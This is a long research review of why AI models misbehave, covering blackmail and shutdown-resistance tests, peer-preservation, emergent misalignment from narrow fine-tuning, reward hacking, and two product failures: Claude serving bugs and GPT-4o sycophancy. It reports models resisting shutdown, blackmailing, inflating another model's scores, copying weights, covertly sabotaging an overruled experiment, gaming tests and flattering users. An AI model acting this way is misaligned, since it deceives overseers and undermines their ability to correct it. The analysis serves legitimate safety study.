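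Later researchers tested parts of that combination. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Hopman and colleagues removed a sentence from the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate then fell from 86% to 18%.

The sentence was a major contributing cause, and anyone who quotes the 86% should mention it. It directed the model's attention to its own future, so it may have worked by prompting self-preserving reasoning. Both factors could then have been necessary in the same runs, so we can't conclude that the prompt caused four-fifths of the blackmail and self-preservation at most the rest. The sentence also doesn't explain the remaining 18% blackmail rate.

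*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined how models reason in the blackmail scenario. The researchers used four models with public weights, including DeepSeek R1, and collected from each one 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they had the model continue from that point 100 times, then compared the outcomes with and without that sentence's content. Models often repeat an idea after researchers delete it, so they also looked for continuations in which the idea never came back.

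Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the outcomes. The effect, measured by KL divergence, a statistical distance, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If half the runs ended in blackmail, that would be a change of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that declarations of self-preservation are probably rationalisations, and their test supports this. They go further in saying that the result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behaviour. A preference for self-preservation could affect which plans a model generates without being stated, and deleting a statement of it would not remove the preference. The plans they found more influential than the declarations were plans to stop the shutdown. A sentence proposing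 to threaten the executive is also so close to the act itself that its effect on whether the model threatens him is unsurprising.

Role-play is another possible cause, since the scenario reads like a thriller. But Anthropic found that models were more likely to act to preserve themselves in runs where they wrote that they thought the situation was real. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the simplest version of the role-play account, in which models misbehave because they recognise that the scenario is fictional.

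### What changed when Anthropic changed the training

Anthropic also looked for a cause in Claude's training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three hypotheses. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Other training, such as training to complete tasks, might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in its initial training on large amounts of text.

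Kutasov and colleagues favour the third. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail scenario required the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. In a related test, in which a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model had learned safe behaviour partly as a trait of the character Claude.

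They then changed the training in several ways. The first two rows below give the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The third row gives only the blackmail rate, from a different experiment.

| Added training | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% |
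| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | about 3% |
| Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and stories of well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

A smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the much larger sets of similar scenarios. None of these conversations involved an AI facing shutdown, so the model could not have memorised the right response to that situation from them. General training in ethical reasoning could counteract blackmail, whatever had made it likely.

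This supports the claim that the earlier safety training was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because good training might suppress blackmail whatever its source. Stories about well-behaved AIs could help even if stories about evil ones had done no harm. To test the science-fiction explanation directly, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without stories about evil AIs.

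Kutasov and colleagues reject the other two hypotheses partly because models became better behaved during further training by trial and reward. But the run they describe used only exercises aimed at harmless behaviour. The result is evidence against the idea that this safety training encouraged blackmail, though it can't show whether training on coding or other long tasks did.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the evaluation that includes the blackmail scenario. But a model can score low on this test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very like the test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in quite different situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score does not guarantee how it would act in situations they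 have not tested.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations. In one, an AI company's research agent has objected to an experiment that would alter a model's ability to report on itself, and the team has overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never interfered covertly. But several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs, stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

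The researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, so these numbers are not typical rates of misbehaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. But the agent's own shutdown was not at stake, so self-preservation alone would not explain these failures. Scoring zero on the blackmail test also did not mean that the newer Claude models would leave the experiment alone.

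### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would protect another AI system from shutdown. They asked eight models to evaluate the other system or manage the files containing its weights, where doing the task faithfully would lead to its shutdown. The instructions never asked the model to prevent the shutdown. The model only learned, from a file or a stored memory, how well it had worked with the other system before.

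All eight models sometimes protected the other system, for instance by inflating its score or keeping a copy of its weights. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a friendly partner in 99.7% of trials of one scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and call the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown more often when a partner was present, in 31% of trials on average compared with 1% without a partner.

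Google DeepMind had reported in March 2026 that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Emphasis on a goal therefore cannot explain all behaviour of this kind. But the prompts and files described a relationship and a threat to it, which could also invite role-play. The team lists four possible explanations: role-play, imitation of the training text, an overextended idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve peers. Song says the team does not know which is right.

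*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern, in which models gave more protection to partners that had been cooperative. The effect sizes were less consistent. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter's team reran that model in its own unchanged setup, it did not reproduce its published figures either. Google may have changed the model between the runs.

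The replicators' most informative addition was a condition that kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, protection of humans and AIs did not differ significantly. With only about 50 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference, but a special loyalty among AIs now seems an unlikely explanation. A tendency to spare others from harm, or to favour a good colleague, fits the results better.

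That kinder motive would not make the behaviour a mistake. Another model classified Kimi K2.5's chain of thought in each run. In 99% of the runs with misbehaviour, it judged that Kimi K2.5 had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. If the classifications are right, these runs were cases of misalignment in the sense defined above, whether or not Kimi K2.5 had any wish to survive.

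### Readings that went beyond the evidence

The shutdown tests do not establish that current models have a survival instinct. The models that DeepMind tested complied whenever the task was finished or the priority was clear, whereas a model with a strong and general drive to survive would be expected to resist in those cases too. Peer-preservation also does not show that AI systems are siding with each other against humans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limits, chiefly because the test settings are artificial. This rating does not mean that the risk is small, and the review covered only models available up to mid-2025.

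Some of the reassuring explanations are also overstated. Unclear instructions explain much of the resistance in Palisade's setting, but they don't explain blackmail by models with no conflicting goal. The sentence that Hopman and colleagues removed accounts for a large part of one model's blackmail rate, but not all of it. Science fiction may well have shaped how models behave in these scenarios, but nobody has tested models trained without it.

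Google DeepMind concluded that its results on shutdown resistance pointed more to accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than to models pursuing their own agenda. That explanation is reasonable for a model that has no instruction about shutdown or can't tell which of two instructions takes priority. It fits Grok 4 less well, because that model still interfered in two-thirds of trials after Palisade told it to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. Grok 4 may have taken the test for a puzzle, but the instruction made the priority clear.

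## Broad misbehaviour after narrow training: a possible common pathway

Nobody has established which part of Claude's training made blackmail likely. In other experiments, researchers know exactly which training they added. They train a finished model further on examples of one fault and find that it also misbehaves on subjects the examples didn't cover, which they call emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code and its controls

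Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with code that contained a security flaw, which the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

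*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of the two control groups became broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Betley's team suggested that whether misbehaviour spreads depends on what the code implies about the assistant. A helpful assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, but only a malicious or careless one would give it to an unsuspecting user.

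Dubiński and colleagues later retested the teaching control with questions reworded to resemble the training requests, including a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never under the ordinary wording. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time. Including a legitimate reason in the training requests therefore prevented most of the spread of misbehaviour, but GPT-4.1 models still showed some when the questions resembled those requests.

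### Other faults with similar effects

Training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI experiments that trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in each subject made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. The team also found broad misalignment in a reasoning model that they trained by reward alone, without giving it bad answers to copy.

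Training on wrong trivia answers can be enough to cause broad misbehaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 such answers. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 after training on insecure code. They scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each question, so these averages reflect how harmful the models' replies could get rather than how often the models misbehaved.

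The models also rated themselves as more harmful after this training, which is some evidence that their behaviour reflects misalignment rather than mistakes. Self-ratings are an imperfect guide, though. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the two smaller models on correct answers, the self-ratings fell further than the harmful behaviour did.

### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

The OpenAI team looked for an internal change that these models shared. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features, on the activity that GPT-4o's original training text produced. This gave them 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened these one at a time in the original model to see which produced misaligned answers.

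Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satire. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model the team examined from every aligned one.

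Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes a bad character more active because such a character would give that advice. The character also has opinions about crime and dictators, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

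Reversing the effect took very little training. After 35 steps of four examples each on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, which was the original fault.

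Such quick recovery may not be general. *An Emergent Mirage*, a 2026 study of how robust the effect is, initially found almost immediate recovery but then traced it largely to differences in the length of the training answers.

### Permission to cheat

Developers would not normally choose to train a model on insecure code, but they can reward cheating by accident. If a coding task counts as solved when its tests pass, a model may learn to make the program exit before any test runs. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded.

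In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that allowed such hacks. The models learned to cheat, and some then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Ordinary safety training on chats removed the misbehaviour from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

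Telling the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable worked better. They still hacked, but misbehaved 75% to 90% less elsewhere. Anthropic's explanation is that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with bad intentions. Learning to cheat against the developer's wishes would then make a model more likely to act like a bad character in other situations, but permission weakens this effect because the model is following instructions. This agrees with Betley's teaching control, in which training on the same code caused less misbehaviour when the user had asked for it.

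The method is called inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced its effect outside Anthropic by training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. One of the prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also tried to replicate the effect outside Anthropic but found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

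Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance, through about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers about hacking became approving, and stayed so when they challenged it. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. A model's answers about hacking are evidently a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it.

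Permission may also confine the misbehaviour to certain prompts instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models seldom gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but some harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought out such answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly the closer the model's internal activity under that prompt is to its activity under the training prompt.

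Anthropic's models differed in that they learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering, which probably helped. In a separate experiment with false trivia answers, Dubiński and colleagues found that similar changes reduced hidden misbehaviour but did not remove it. Under the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in 11.6% of answers if it had learned from its own answers, and in 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Including the reasoning in the training examples halved the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

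### Is the persona necessary?

If a persona is the final common pathway, as excess dopamine may be for psychosis, blocking the persona should prevent the broad misbehaviour regardless of which fault the training contained.

Nadaf tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the model on the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the difference in the model's internal activity to find a small set of directions, which can be called the persona pattern.

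| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, with nothing removed | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona pattern removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random pattern removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Persona pattern removed only after training | 36% fewer than without removal |
| Persona pattern added to the original model | Up to 45.4% |

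The drop to zero is the best evidence that the persona is necessary, but with the pattern removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. There may have been no narrow fault to spread, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the persona carries a fault from one subject to another. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the pattern may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all.

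Removing the pattern after training gave a much weaker result, reducing misbehaviour by about a third (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Either the remaining misbehaviour arises through another pathway, or the removal was too crude to block this one. Vetter and colleagues used single features to bring misaligned models back to near their original rates of misbehaviour, so a persona may account for more of the behaviour in some models than in others.

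How the persona is suppressed also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push, much as dopamine neurons may respond to a blocker by making more dopamine.

### Different training leaves different traces

Fine-tuned models may share a late step in the pathway to misbehaviour even if the earlier steps differ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuned models' activations reflect the subject of their training even when the models process unrelated text. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the change in activations was associated with words such as "stocks" and "investments". Such a trace identifies the training set but may be unrelated to the misbehaviour.

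The models also misbehaved in different ways, which is harder to reconcile with a single pathway. OpenAI's insecure-code models more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while the bad-advice models more often gave harmful advice. Training on absurdly wrong advice made the sarcasm features more active and produced more satirical answers. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so that feature alone cannot account for every model's behaviour.

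In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They divided each change by the most the model's score could have worsened. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but became more discriminatory. The recent model Qwen3.8-27B barely changed under any of the training, perhaps because the fine-tuning method applied to less of its unusual architecture.

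Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested more directly whether different models share a pathway. They identified the direction in which a model's internal activity shifts when it gives misaligned answers, then removed that direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, this cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. If both versions misbehaved through one shared direction, the rate should have fallen in both cases.

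Nadaf found that three independently trained models shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for bad medical and financial advice. The two sets of results are consistent with different kinds of bad advice sharing a step, while insecure code works at least partly by another route. OpenAI's toxic persona feature was active after training on either bad advice or insecure code, so the routes may still overlap in GPT-4o.

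### Rival and additional explanations

Li and colleagues think that talk of an evil persona is misleading. In their account, a model misbehaves most on questions that resemble its harmful training examples. They measured this resemblance as distance in the model's internal activity before the harmful training. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

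This is good evidence that the spread is uneven and depends on the training data. The persona account, unlike this evidence, explains why answers to nearby questions become malicious instead of merely wrong. Li and colleagues object to the persona account because models instructed to be evil show no such link with distance. That is true on average, but in Olmo, one of their four models, the link was about as strong after the instruction (−0.66) as after the fine-tuning (−0.65). A persona that becomes active mainly in familiar contexts would fit most of the data from both sides.

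Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so part of the effect comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. This account complements the persona account, since a model could shift towards a bad character and also play every character more crudely.

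Another candidate cause is conflict between the training answers and what the model already knows. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that this conflict can induce misalignment, which might explain why false trivia does so much damage. Individual examples also differ greatly in their effect, so the subject of a dataset describes the cause only roughly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%.

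### The comparison with dopamine

The case for the persona resembles the case for dopamine in psychosis. Strengthening a persona feature can produce malice in a model that has had no harmful training, much as amphetamine can bring on psychosis, and suppressing the feature reduces the malice. The toxic persona feature also responds to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards) that ask the model to play a character. These results are convincing evidence that the persona contributes, but they can't show that every harmful training set works through it.

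Suppressing a persona feature while a model runs does not change the weights that activate it, just as an antipsychotic can relieve psychosis without removing the source of the excess dopamine. Changing the weights may not be enough either. Nadaf edited the persona pattern out of a model's weights, but the dose of the pattern that triggered misbehaviour in the unedited model also triggered it in the edited one.

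Training on harmless data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 harmless conversations, which brought misaligned answers close to zero. A system prompt that asked for answers as Python code raised the rate about tenfold, though only to 0.41%. When they instead mixed harmless conversations into the original training data, with 10% harmless conversations and 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions but 25% of the time with the coding prompt. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have concluded that the insecure code had done almost no harm.

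## Two product failures that developers traced to several causes

A model's answers can also get worse after training because of the servers or settings used to run it. The company can inspect both and undo a change within hours. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of a failure that had drawn many complaints. Anthropic found separate faults that had occurred at the same time, while OpenAI suspected that its changes had caused harm only in combination.

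### Three bugs behind worse answers from Claude

In early August 2025 some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback until late August, when the reports became more frequent and the company opened an investigation. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September, describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. Anthropic published the share of affected requests for only one of them.

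| Bug | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | No figure |
| Faulty selection of the next token | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; undone 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure |

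The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked two days later. That share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a small share of misrouted messages can affect that many people. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The actual errors were not independent, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while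 others saw nothing wrong.

The second bug was a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that did not belong, so an English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third had a longer history. To choose the next token, Claude's software ranks the possible tokens by probability, using several chips at once. In December 2024 engineers noticed that it sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. The following August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, which translates the code for the chips. The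 software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results.

### Explanations that stopped too soon

In its first public explanation, Anthropic named a single cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice in which the company attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an update to the software that runs the models. The dates match those of the corrupted output. Anthropic had already undone the update for Opus 4.1, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for several more days, and the other two bugs were still active.

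On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running incident report, described two separate bugs, apparently the routing error and the compiler bug, as resolved. Three days later, the company found that the second bug also affected Opus 3. These explanations were mostly incomplete rather than false, but the company was wrong to call the bugs resolved, and its engineers were wrong to believe that numerical precision fully explained the dropped tokens.

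Several things delayed the diagnosis. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and together they looked like random deterioration. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

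Symptoms were also a poor guide to the cause in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that some answers switched to another language mid-sentence, much as Claude's had, but the cause was a bug in a method for restricting the model's output to a required format. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI's team found several small faults behind users' complaints, including slightly worse performance on older hardware, but no single large one. It also found changes in how people used the tool.

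Many Claude users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality on purpose to save computing power. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) notes that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August. It suggests that Anthropic either rushed out the limits and broke something, or deliberately degraded the model and lied. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the problems to the bugs alone.

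The three bugs are enough to explain much of what users saw, and the published technical detail makes the denial more credible. Outsiders still can't check the routing figures, and three accidental causes don't rule out a deliberate fourth, but there is no direct evidence of one. Users were right to connect the decline with the management of computing resources. A change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic made the routing error much worse, and the other two bugs involved methods meant to make the software run faster.

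### When a fix seems to fail

The bugs overlapped in time but probably affected mostly different answers, so each fix should have helped some users even if total complaints rose. Anthropic undid the faulty update for Opus 4.1 on 28 August, and complaints spiked the next day, when the traffic change sent more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anyone who judged the first fix by total complaints would have thought it useless or even harmful.

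On 4 September Anthropic began to fix the routing and undid the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5. If complaints fell afterwards, engineers could not have told from the total how much each fix had contributed. They would have had to compare complaints by model, platform and server.

A fix that works can also lead engineers to blame the wrong fault. Undoing the August token-selection code presumably restored the old workaround, so the bad answers would have stopped even though the approximate method was still broken. An engineer who stopped there would have blamed the new code. Anthropic kept investigating and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

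### The same pattern in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, similarly traces complaints about Claude Code in March and April to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to save computing costs. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the reasoning behind its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. From 16 to 20 April the system prompt included an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses.

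Each change affected different users at different times, and their combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the deletion bug from Anthropic's staff in most sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different versions of the program than the public was, and that the tests were too narrow to detect the effect of the prompt change.

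An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude was reasoning less and doing less research before editing code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News in early April. He said that a change in February had hidden the reasoning from users without reducing it, and that this had probably distorted her analysis. He also pointed to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", a setting in which the model decides how long to reason. He did not mention the deletion bug, which was still active.

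One of the causes he named, the change in default effort, came in March, too late to explain most of the fall in reasoning, which Laurenzo's analysis placed before the end of February. All three changes in the final account have the same timing problem, so if the February fall was real, something else caused it.

Cherny later checked five conversations from another user and ruled out the default, because every request had asked for high effort. Claude had invented details on turns where it had not reasoned, so he suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got similarly poor results. With several causes active at once, the remedy could have worked for one user and failed for the other, though two reports can also differ by chance. Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes Anthropic eventually named.

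The suspicion of deliberate cuts also returned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, describes widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. Its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is harder to apply here than in 2025, because it knew from its own tests, before lowering the default effort, that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results. It lowered the default openly, to reduce delays and help users stay within their limits, and later called this the wrong tradeoff.

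Unlike the other two changes, the word limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, according to Anthropic. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, they found that this line caused a 3% drop on one test. They measured that effect with the rest of the prompt in place, so the line might have been harmless without the other changes.

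### GPT-4o's changes looked good one at a time

A combination like this may explain the failure of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also reinforced anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

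OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Three days later, it gave a more complicated explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI builds such updates by testing many adjustments separately and then combining them. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial alone.

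OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals, the scores that guide post-training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

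It was least sure about memory, which in some cases made sycophancy worse but did not seem to increase it broadly. Later studies of other models have not resolved this. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and asked five models for personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. Another model judged whether the advice contained any criticism of the student. The profiles increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems made five models more sycophantic than giving them the earlier conversations did. Memory is a plausible contributing cause, but its effect depends on the rest of the system, and neither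 study shows what memory did in the April update.

### Why OpenAI released the update

The update did well on most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. Those who got the update seemed to like it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were more likely to return every day.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up an internal discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed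 one in 2022.

The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers people liked. If flattery earns approval, a more flattering model will do well on both the trial and the reward signal. The expert testers' doubts were less precise, but they depended less on user approval, the measure that had helped to create the problem.

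### What removing one change could show

OpenAI softened the behaviour with a new system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The prompt helped quickly, but that did not show what had caused the behaviour, just as the effectiveness of antipsychotic drugs does not show what causes schizophrenia.

Restoring the earlier version undid all the update's changes at once, so it could not show which of them had mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. The company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The April changes therefore made an existing problem worse, and comparing the two versions cannot explain the sycophancy that was already there.

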